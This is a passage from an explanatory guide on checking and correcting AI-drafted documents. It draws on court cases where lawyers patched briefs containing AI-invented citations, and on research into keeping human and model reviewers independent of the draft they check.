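### Carrying checks over to a new draft

Regeneration resets the checking: an earlier check still counts only if the new draft makes the same claim from the same source. Suppose the economist has confirmed from the official statistics that the East's vacancy rate was 7.0% in March. The new draft could mention that figure in several ways:

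- "In March, 7.0% of nursing posts in the East were vacant." This is the same claim, so the check carries over.
- "Vacancies in the East have risen to 7.0%." The figure carries over, but nobody has checked the rise.
- "In the East, 7.0% of hospital nursing posts are vacant." This is a new claim about a different group of posts, even though the number matches.

Matching is much easier if the economist recorded each check when making it, with the exact claim, the source, the page or table, and the date. The record should also include the three errors, so the economist can look for them in the new draft.

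The more of a draft the economist has already checked, the more extra checking it takes to regenerate the draft instead of patching it. After a patch, the economist has 30 unchecked claims, plus any that depend on the corrections. If a new draft also has 40 claims and 5 of them match confirmed ones, 35 need checking, which is only slightly more. If the economist had already checked all 40 original claims, a patch would leave only the dependent claims to recheck, while a new draft in which half the claims matched confirmed ones would leave 20 to check.

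### Keeping part of the draft

The economist can also keep the verified passages and replace the others. The safest way to lock a passage is to make it impossible for the model to change. For example, the economist can number the sentences and ask the model to return only the ones it rewrites, with their numbers. A person or a simple program then puts the new sentences into the old document and leaves the rest unchanged. Comparing the two versions afterwards confirms that nothing went wrong in the copying.

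A lock also prevents necessary changes. If the economist had locked the recommendation to start in the North before correcting the table, the recommendation would have stayed in the document. Before locking anything, the economist should trace which passages depend on the corrections and leave those unlocked.

When most of the errors are in one section, such as the one on costs, the economist can regenerate that section alone. The model needs the confirmed figures and definitions from the rest of the analysis, or the new section may contradict them. If the other sections count only registered nurses and the new one includes midwives, every figure can match its source while the cost per nurse is still wrong. After regenerating the section, the economist has to check every claim in it, along with the summary, the recommendations and any other passage that relied on the old version.

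## What happened when lawyers patched filings with invented citations?

Court decisions contain some of the most detailed public accounts of people repairing AI-drafted work. When a lawyer files a brief, the document that sets out one side's legal argument, the opponent has good reason to look up its citations. If one turns out to be invented, the judge often orders the lawyer to explain where it came from. The judge's decision then describes what the lawyer corrected, how quickly, and what was still wrong afterwards.

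### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a brief in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, and that existing law supports their arguments or that they have a serious case for changing it. In 1989 the Supreme Court called this responsibility personal and nondelegable. A lawyer who leaves the checking to a colleague, an assistant or a program is therefore still responsible for the result. Many state courts have a similar rule.

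A judge who finds a violation can fine the lawyer, make them pay some of the other side's costs, or strike the brief, which means the court ignores it. The penalty should be no heavier than needed to deter that lawyer and others from doing the same thing.

The certificate covers the whole document, and a corrected brief is a new filing with a new certificate. A lawyer who fixes two citations and files again has vouched a second time for all the others. Rule 11 does encourage correction. An opponent who wants a penalty must first send the lawyer the motion and wait 21 days, and cannot file it if the lawyer withdraws or properly corrects the brief in that time. But a judge can also act without a motion, and then the lawyer has no grace period.

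The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal judge decided in June 2023. Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, reported that a lawyer named Schwartz had used ChatGPT to find precedents for a passenger's claim over an injury on a 2019 flight, and that several of the cases it supplied were not real. The judge wrote that one of the fake decisions looked superficially like a real one but contained "gibberish". According to MSBA, Maryland's state bar association, the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000 between them. The two lawyers also had to write to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed one of six fake cases.

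When the airline's lawyers in *Mata* pointed out that the cited cases did not exist, Schwartz and his colleague kept defending them instead of trying to patch the brief. The judge treated that as bad faith. Judges in later cases have also paid close attention to what lawyers did after being told of an error.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material in filings, which listed several hundred by the end of 2025. A case is included only if somebody noticed the invented material and a court wrote about it. If a lawyer finds a fake citation before filing and then checks all the others, the database has no record of it. The cases can therefore show how patches fail, but not how often. Judges also decide whether a lawyer was honest and careful, and they have no reason to ask whether a patched brief would have contained fewer errors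 than a new one.

### Two citations queried, two citations replaced

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, the lawyers corrected only the errors others had pointed out. Jackie Lacey had sued State Farm, an insurance company, alleging that it denied or delayed coverage in bad faith. State Farm withheld some internal documents, claiming they were confidential legal communications. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle part of the case on its behalf. Wilner asked both sides for short briefs on the documents.

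Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to write an outline and sent it to K&L Gates without mentioning the AI. The lawyers there put the material into the brief without asking how the outline had been written, and nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

Wilner found the brief persuasive and went to read some of the decisions it cited. One of them, *National Steel Products*, was real but did not contain a long quotation that the brief attributed to it. Wilner could not find another, *Booth v. Allstate*. At about 4 pm, Wilner emailed the lawyers to ask them to check those two citations. By 6 pm they had filed a new version.

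| Version | Filed on 14 April 2025 | *National Steel Products* (a real case) | *Booth v. Allstate* (an invented case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About noon | An invented quotation | Cited for a sentence about what California courts think |
| Second | About 4 pm | The same quotation, with stray characters typed into it | Unchanged |
| Third | About 6 pm | A real quotation from the decision, with the wrong page number | Replaced by an Arizona decision, with the sentence about California courts left in place |

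The second version was meant only to fix the position of some screenshots, and it apparently crossed with Wilner's email. An associate at K&L Gates sent the third version, which patched the two references, and wrote, without mentioning AI, that the lawyers had included them "inadvertently" and had since "addressed and updated" them.

In the *Booth* correction, the lawyers repaired a citation instead of a claim, as Deloitte did with the footnotes in its Australian report. The sentence that cited *Booth* said California courts are especially sceptical when an insurer accused of bad faith claims confidentiality for too many documents. Without *Booth*, the lawyers had no California case for that sentence, but they kept it and cited an Arizona Supreme Court decision that may have relied partly on California law.

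Wilner was not satisfied, and the next day he ordered a sworn account of what had happened, including whether anyone had used AI. He also ordered one of two named lawyers to personally review every citation and quotation in the first version. The lawyers had three days to comply. About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited authorities did not exist, and several quotations attributed to real decisions were fake. Some errors were only wrong page numbers, which Wilner considered mild. The third version, which the lawyers had presented as corrected, still contained about half a dozen errors from the AI outline.

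The lawyers could have quickly discovered that the problem went beyond the two bad citations in the email. If 6 of the 25 citations that Wilner had not queried were wrong, checking five of them at random would have had a 78% chance of turning up at least one error.

In May 2025 Wilner found that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". Wilner faulted them for not disclosing or checking the AI outline, but suggested that the worst part was filing the defective revision without disclosing the AI use. By then the lawyers knew that something was seriously wrong with the research and had a chance to correct it.

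Wilner struck every version of the brief and refused Lacey's request for the documents, although the lawyers, not Lacey, had made the errors. The two firms had to pay $31,100: $26,100 for the special master's time on the matter and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal fees. Lacey did not have to pay anything. Wilner imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer, because their later admissions and apologies had been full and sincere.

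Lacey's side noted that the invented citations were roughly right about the law. Wilner had said the same earlier but called it a weak defence. A judge expects to be able to check a statement against its citation, which was impossible here. Wilner had nearly relied on the fake cases in an order, and later lawyers might then have cited them as real authority.

### Removing the quotation marks

The correction in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery over the advance payment of legal fees, dealt with more of the brief but changed even less of its substance. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) writes that the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief on 22 January. Five days later, the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs'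 lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted using AI to revise the text without verifying the citations, attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief.

The corrected brief still contained the false statements of law, but without quotation marks around them. For example, it still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with the company's. That idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about somebody using company funds for personal benefit.

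Removing the quotation marks can make an error harder to find. A reader can search the decision for a quotation's exact words and get a definite answer in seconds. Without the quotation marks, the reader has to read the decision and judge whether the sentence summarizes it fairly. The corrected brief would have passed two checks that many people would think of first, whether the case exists and whether the quotations are accurate, but it would still have misled the court about *Perconti*.

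The defendants wrote again, listing the remaining errors and adding that the plaintiffs' earlier briefs on another motion had similar problems. On 29 January Rollo replied that the authorities were real and supported the arguments. Rollo also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors privately before going to the court. Will rejected that complaint because parties must confer so that they can settle disputes, and false citations leave them nothing to negotiate.

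Rollo's side won the underlying dispute in February, but Will kept the question of the AI errors open. The order of 1 July required Rollo and the firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to explain why they should not face sanctions. The questions included why the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false statements, and whether Rollo had personally read the cited decisions when preparing it.

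The lawyer and the firm apologised and asked the court not to impose sanctions, Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports. Another firm then asked to submit more information about what it called inconsistencies in their account, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions*. In November Will ordered Rollo to pay the court $2,500 personally and did not penalise the firm. The court found a lack of care in failing to verify the brief, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

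Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) gives more detail on how the brief was produced. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. Rollo used it to help draft and shorten arguments, gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without personally verifying the authorities. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had taken its AI ethics training. Under the court's own Rule 11, exceptional circumstances can relieve a firm of responsibility for its lawyers' violations, and Will counted those safeguards as such circumstances, although they had not stopped the false statements from reaching the court twice.

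Lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, made the same kind of correction with worse results. According to *Use of AI hallucinated cases results in 100K in penalties*, an article on a law firm's website, the plaintiffs' lawyer rejected the sanctions the other side proposed and wrote that the plaintiffs would answer any motion with a notice of corrections. The court found the notice superficial. In some places the notice deleted a fabricated quotation but left the surrounding text unchanged, and in others it removed the quotation marks around a false statement of law but kept the statement.

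The court fined the lawyer $15,500 for 15 nonexistent cases and 8 fabricated quotations, or $500 per case and $1,000 per quotation. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), an article on the Washington State bar's blog, NWSidebar, describes what appears to be the same decision. The court struck the briefs and did not let the plaintiffs file new ones. It also permanently dismissed their claims and awarded the defendants legal fees, partly because there was evidence that a client had taken part. The dismissal therefore can't be attributed to the weak correction alone.

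In both cases the lawyers treated the errors as problems of punctuation or formatting. The economist could make the same mistake with the claim that cites a real study for a result the study does not contain. Changing "the study found that 60% of leavers cited pay" to "research suggests that most leavers cite pay" removes the figure a reader could check but keeps the unsupported claim.

### Courts that would not take a corrected version

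Even a complete correction may come too late. *Kohls v. Ellison* was a challenge to a Minnesota law against spreading deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) to influence an election. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with written testimony from two professors, including Jeff Hancock, who studies communication at Stanford and is an expert on misinformation. Hancock had drafted his testimony with the help of GPT-4o, and it cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

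The challengers spotted the fake citations. Hancock admitted the errors, explained in detail how they had happened and stood by every substantive point, including the ones those citations were meant to support. By then the deadline for evidence had passed, so Ellison's office apologised and asked permission to file an amended declaration.

In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Professor Hancock's entire declaration, so the court had no need to consider the amended version. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*, the judge accepted that the mistake was innocent, called Hancock's explanation plausible and commended Hancock and Ellison for promptly admitting the errors. But Hancock had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and the judge concluded that the fake citations had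 shattered his credibility with the court.

Nobody therefore tested whether the amended declaration was accurate, and it may well have been. The decision is about trust. A judge who finds a bad citation in a brief can look up the law, but is less able to check an expert's opinion, because judges turn to experts on subjects they don't know themselves. A minister who reads the economist's analysis is in much the same position. If the minister learns that the first version cited a nonexistent study, a flawless second version may not persuade them.

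The court admitted the testimony of the other professor, Jevin West, which addressed many of the same issues. The attorney general therefore still had some expert support, because the two declarations had separate authors and an error in one was no reason to doubt the other.

A New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, lasted much longer. Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner representing Affable Avenue, filed a brief with false citations on 20 June 2025. A lawyer for another defendant told him about them two days later. Feldman did not tell the court, and on 26 June Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered an explanation. Feldman asked to file an amended brief that would fix the citations and add material about recent events.

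*Counsel, You've Suddenly Gone All Literary on Me*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces Judge Failla's reasons for refusing to accept Feldman's amended brief. Feldman claimed to have acknowledged the errors immediately, but had waited until the court asked. Feldman called the errors inadvertent, but Failla considered citing cases without looking them up a series of deliberate choices. The amended brief would also have developed an argument about arbitration that the first one had barely raised, and Failla did not want Feldman to gain from having filed a poor brief. However, Failla left open whether Feldman might later correct the other arguments.

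The explanation contained a new error, a quotation attributed to the *Mata* decision that does not appear there. Failla traced the quotation to a 2023 article about the case. Failla had also noticed that the explanation's polished style, with a long quotation from Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*, was nothing like the letter full of typing errors that Feldman filed a few days later. Failla evidently suspected that a language model had written the explanation, but made no such finding in the decision.

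More errors followed. In August 2025 Feldman apologised for a false citation in another brief and blamed a "clerical error", according to Law360's *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute* (2025). In February 2026 Failla struck the filings of Feldman's client, Affable Avenue, and entered a default judgment against it, so it lost the case without a decision on its arguments. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) counts three occasions when Feldman filed invented cases or misattributed quotations. Failla also found that Feldman had answered the court's questions untruthfully, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). The post adds that Affable Avenue may now be able to sue Feldman for malpractice.

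Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge later ordered a lawyer, who appears to be Feldman, to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI errors. The lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly.

Of these cases, *Flycatcher* comes closest to regeneration. Feldman's later filings were new documents, so they did not carry over the first brief's citations, but they had the same author and apparently the same lack of checking, and they contained new errors. Something similar happened in *LeTennier*, a New York appeal. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lawyer cited many of the fake cases after being alerted to the problem. The court imposed $5,000 for the invented cases and a further $2,500 each on the lawyer and the client for pursuing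 a frivolous appeal.

### When correcting the errors helped

Other lawyers and firms have received little or no punishment after admitting errors and dealing with them. The clearest example is the law firm Gordon Rees, where a lawyer cited invented cases in documents filed in an Alabama bankruptcy court. After the court demanded an explanation, the firm paid the other parties more than $55,000 in legal fees, trained its lawyers and introduced a policy on checking citations. In a decision excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the judge concluded that the firm had not acted in bad faith and did not sanction it. ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, reports that the judge did reprimand the lawyer.

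Gordon Rees also had its own lawyers investigate that lawyer's other filings. If the errors came from one person's habit of filing AI output unchecked, then every brief that person had written recently was suspect, including those no opponent had complained about. Among the corrections in these cases, this one went furthest beyond the errors others had found. The economist would be doing the equivalent by checking the ministry's other reports from the same model and instructions after discovering that the draft's references were written to fit its claims.

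The firm Buchalter also escaped sanctions after an associate who had used AI for "wordsmithing" took the blame. According to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*, the firm told the court it would not charge for work on the faulty document and had blocked unapproved AI products on its computers. The associate would take courses on AI and, with the firm, proposed to give $5,000 to a legal charity.

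These outcomes do not show whether correcting the briefs persuaded the judges, because Gordon Rees and Buchalter also apologised, gave up money and changed their procedures at about the same time. Large firms can afford measures that a lawyer working alone cannot. In their decisions, the judges wrote much more about the fees, policies and training than about whether the corrected documents were free of errors.

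Judges have also penalized lawyers on the same brief differently. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who had signed filings with false authorities had violated Rule 11, and set each lawyer's penalty according to their role. South Carolina Lawyers Weekly reports that the local lawyer on the case was fined $1,000 after admitting to signing without checking, expressing remorse and describing steps to prevent a repeat. A junior lawyer was admonished but not fined, because the supervising lawyers had neither asked nor expected them to check the substance.

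In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in a Delaware case found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for the errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Admitting fault seems to have helped in both the Kansas and Delaware cases, although it did not remove the fine in Kansas, and the late delivery of the brief may have mattered as much in Delaware.

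Disclosing errors before anyone asks can also help. In *United States v. Cohen*, a New York case from 2024, a defence lawyer voluntarily told the court that citations in a colleague's brief could not be verified, and the judge declined to find bad faith. But a court may still consider sanctions after a lawyer discloses errors. In a Delaware patent case, a lawyer disclosed that AI had put multiple errors into a brief that both sides had filed jointly. Judge Choe-Groves still ordered the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose sanctions, and held a hearing in August 2026.

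A false explanation can be worse than the original errors. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed a document with fabricated quotations and misstated decisions. When the court asked about them, the prosecutor replied that the document was a draft filed by mistake, and did not mention AI. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's own lawyers, found that the prosecutor had knowingly and intentionally violated the duty to be honest with the court. The quotations had come from an AI tool, so any other passage from that tool needed checking too. A court that believed the prosecutor would instead have expected the final version to be sound.

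Sanctions are therefore a poor measure of how accurate a correction was. The court excluded Hancock's testimony despite his prompt and candid correction, while the firm in *Leiske* avoided a penalty even though its lawyer's correction had left false statements in the brief. Fines also depend on the court, the lawyer's role and the other side's costs. Someone choosing between patching and regenerating a draft can learn more from the errors that remained in the corrected versions than from the size of the fines.

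A lawyer who writes for the blog Delaware Litigation draws on *Leiske* to advise telling the court promptly, taking full responsibility, explaining how the mistake happened, and filing a completely correct version. The last step takes the most work. Wilner's order in *Lacey* described how to do it, with one named person opening every cited source and comparing it with what the brief said about it, including the citations nobody had questioned. For the economist, that means checking all 40 claims. The ministry is also less likely than a court to get a second warning, because no opposing lawyer is paid to look up the analysis's sources.

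## How can a check be kept independent of the draft?

An opposing lawyer checks a brief well because they look up the citations themselves and would be glad to find one missing. A ministry has to create that kind of distance on purpose. Suppose the economist has corrected the three wrong claims and asks a colleague to check the whole analysis. The colleague's check can lose its independence in four ways:

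- They read the draft before the evidence, so its figures and outline affect what they look for.
- They work from a copy that shows the economist's corrections, and concentrate on the marked passages.
- They correct an error themselves and then decide whether their own correction is right.
- They give the check to a model that tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft.

### Writing down an answer before opening the draft

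The colleague can start with the ministry's question and the sources, but not the draft. They write down the national vacancy rate, the main reasons nurses leave, and how sure they are of each answer. Then they open the draft and write down a reason whenever they change one of their answers.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who decided which of 33 possible findings each of 40 dog X-rays showed. Some saw an AI system's answers from the start, while the others had to enter provisional answers first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed their provisional answers, and they took no longer overall.

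The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who answered before seeing its answers also rejected some good advice. Still, seeing the AI's answers from the start improved accuracy only slightly, because the radiologists also adopted its errors. The order made very little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with more favourable results for using the AI first. In the trial, 70 physicians received written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%, but the difference from 82% could be chance. They were also slightly faster, at 631 seconds per case compared with 688, but that could be chance too. They did clearly better on the final diagnosis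 and next steps, by about 9%.

The AI alone scored nearly 90% in this trial, so a physician who followed it would usually have done well. Three of the ten claims in the economist's draft were wrong, so staying close to it is much less likely to work well.

People who write down an answer before seeing the AI's can still shift towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and on average they ended up about halfway between their own estimate and the AI's. Someone who had estimated 40% and then saw 60% would typically settle near 50%. The effect appeared stronger under time pressure. But the written answer at least shows how far the person moved, so someone can ask whether any evidence justified the change.

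It also helps if the colleague records how confident they are in their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people who had answered a question and then saw a different answer from an AI. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time when it was highest. If the colleague is unsure why nurses leave, they should go back to the exit surveys before reading the draft's explanation, since they are most likely to give up an answer they are unsure of.

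### Opening the source instead of the summary

For most of the 40 claims, the colleague can find the source, write down the relevant figure or finding, and then compare it with the draft, without doing a separate analysis. They should not rely on the draft's quotation or a model's account of the source, because both may contain the error they are looking for.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured how much it matters which parts of an AI's work a checker sees. They asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

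People judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly without help and 73.3% when they saw only the search results and quotations. No other combination improved accuracy significantly. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

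When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with people from the same pool, who by then had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate. An experienced economist may therefore gain little accuracy from a model's selection of quotations, though it could still save them time. If they use the quotations, they should hide the model's opinion and read each quotation in its original passage, because a genuine sentence can mislead out of context.

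Models are very good at checking a text against itself, which is easier than checking it against the evidence. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 300 radiology reports with 335 known errors to three radiologists and to Qwen3, a model from Alibaba. The model found and correctly classified 96% of the errors in about 6 seconds per report, compared with 45–67% in about a minute per report for the radiologists.

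All of these errors were visible in the text. For example, a fracture might appear in the description but not in the conclusion. Neither the radiologists nor the model saw the scans, so if the original radiologist had overlooked a fracture entirely, the report would have been consistent and would have passed. Similarly, a model could quickly flag for the economist that the table and the summary give different vacancy rates for the North, but someone has to open the official statistics to learn which is right.

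### Hiding the first reviewer's findings

In many European countries, two people examine every breast-screening scan, and some programmes hide the first reader's decision from the second. The English screening software shows a blinded second reader only the word "Entered" in place of the first decision. The economist can do much the same by giving the colleague a clean copy of the analysis and not discussing it until both have listed the errors they found. A third person then settles any disagreements.

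*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1.1 million women in England to compare second readers who knew the first reader's decision (informed) with those who didn't (blind). Among women at their first screening, knowing the decision made second readers more likely to agree with a recall for further tests, but no less likely to propose one when the first reader had not. When the first reader wanted a recall, informed second readers agreed 74.7% of the time and blind ones 69.8%. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, both informed and blind second readers wanted one in about 2.3% of cases.

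These extra agreements matter because disagreement between the two readers triggers a further review that usually doesn't happen when they agree. With blind second readers, the programme recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% compared with 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. Some of that difference probably comes from the screening centres rather than the blinding, because the first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, even though they made their decisions first.

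A Dutch screening programme alternated monthly between blind and informed second readers, which makes for a fairer comparison. Cooper and colleagues report that it caught 83% of cancers with blind readers and 76% with informed ones, but that blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The Dutch programme referred every woman on whom the readers disagreed, whereas the English one had a further review to filter out false alarms. Two blind reviewers at the ministry will also produce more queries, so somebody needs to settle them.

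A second reader can catch what the first missed, but this takes a lot of reading and produces false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 scans in which the first readers found 616 cancers. Blind second readers found another 82, about one for every 1,200 scans, and recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. Errors in AI drafts are far more common than cancers in screening, so a second reviewer of the nurse analysis should find an error much sooner.

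Second readers who see a first reader's marks correct some of the first reader's errors. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) studied second readers who saw the marks of either a radiologist or an AI system. The first reader had missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in 20 of them. Of 394 false alarms, the second readers let 201 stand. No second readers worked without the marks, so the study can't show how many of the second readers' errors the marks caused.

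Second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong reading when it came from an AI rather than a person. Some of the AI's mistakes may have been easier to see, because they included calcium deposits that were obviously harmless. Readers also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI (19.1%, compared with 13.6% when they didn't). The economist should therefore tell the colleague that a model wrote the draft, but not which claims have already passed or failed a check.

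Such information gets out easily. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme in which the list of waiting cases already showed whether the AI had classified a scan as normal. Some radiologists used that information to choose which software to read the scan with. For the nurse analysis, a file name ending in "corrected" or an email that says "it's mostly fine now" could reveal just as much.

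Sharing one AI critique among several reviewers can also make them less independent of each other. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small test in which four people received the same AI-written critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, the narrower spread could be chance, but anyone who saw only the later ratings might easily have mistaken them for independent agreement.

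### Separating the fixer from the checker

If the economist corrects a claim, the colleague should check the new sentence against the source without reading the economist's explanation of the correction. Someone who has just worked out why a figure should be 4.8% will find it hard to notice that they read the wrong row of the table.

No controlled trial seems to have tested this rule with people and written reports. The closest evidence is Tanveer (2026), *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each answer, and Gemini revised the rejected ones. The reviewer was either the same Gemini model or a model from another developer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

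| | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 85% | 56% |
| Right answers rejected | 35% | 2% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Final score out of 100 | 58 | 64 |

Gemini was unexpectedly harsh on its own work. It wrongly rejected 18 correct answers but left 15 of them unchanged. It changed the other three, and all three became wrong. The difference between the final scores, 58 and 64, could be chance, and gpt-oss-20b may simply have been the better reviewer. A much weaker third model, Llama 3.1 8B, reviewed the same answers and changed none of them, so a separate checker is useful only if it is also competent.

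### Giving a model reviewer a clean start

Models can be useful critics. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 comments by human and AI reviewers on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers' comments were more often correct, important and well supported than those of the top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers also raised valid points that people had missed. But they made more factual errors, so the economist has to check each criticism against the sources before acting on it.

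*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. They also complained that the AI misread some equations and tables and had trouble telling major problems from minor ones.

The simplest way to get such a critique is to ask for it in the conversation that produced the draft, where the model still has its instructions and earlier reasoning. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared this with pasting only the finished text into a new conversation. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors, and the same model reviewed them.

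| How the model reviewed | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the drafting conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| A second time, in the same conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Once, in a new conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% |

On a score that combines the two columns, a review in a new conversation was significantly better than a second review in the old one, but not significantly better than a single review in the old one. In this test, seeing an earlier review seems to have done more harm than seeing the drafting conversation. Software matched the findings to the planted errors and counted any real error that Song had not planted as a false alarm, so the last column probably understates how many findings were right.

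Telling a model to ignore something in its prompt may not work. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the prompt included the physician's answer, and 3% of the time when it included only the case. The economist should leave their own conclusions and earlier reviews out of the prompt. The ministry's question should stay in, because without it the reviewer can't notice that the draft answers a different one.

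The prompt also shouldn't mention how many errors to expect. After finding 3 wrong claims in 10, the economist might reasonably tell the model that the other 30 probably contain nine more. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested the effect of giving such a number. Six models looked for language errors in 123 four-sentence passages. An annotator had marked three to seven errors in each. Some prompts overstated the number of errors by two, and others understated it by two.

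The error counts stated in the two prompts differed by four. The GPT and Claude models' reported counts differed by 3.3 to 3.7, or 82–94% of that gap. The two Gemini models' counts changed by about 0.2 or less, but they reported too few errors whatever the prompt said. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported one when asked neutrally, correcting "theirselves" to "themselves". When told to find six, it repeated that correction and added five false ones, including four about spaces that weren't in the text. On another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11 reported errors to 2 when the prompt stated a number that was too low.

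Even telling the models the true number of errors hardly helped them find the right ones. On 83 passages, it raised their average score for reporting the correct number of errors by 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. These were errors of grammar and wording, and nobody has repeated the test with factual claims in a report. With neutral prompts, GPT-5.4 reported about seven too many errors per passage. So the economist can use a model's list as leads, but its length is a poor estimate of how many errors remain.

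### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Using a different model as the reviewer may make a check more independent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on the same 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 64 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 and missed the other 65.

That gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The scoring may also have disadvantaged Claude, because the software looked for Korean keywords and Claude wrote many of its reviews in English.

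*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of system, a model built specifically for making judgments.

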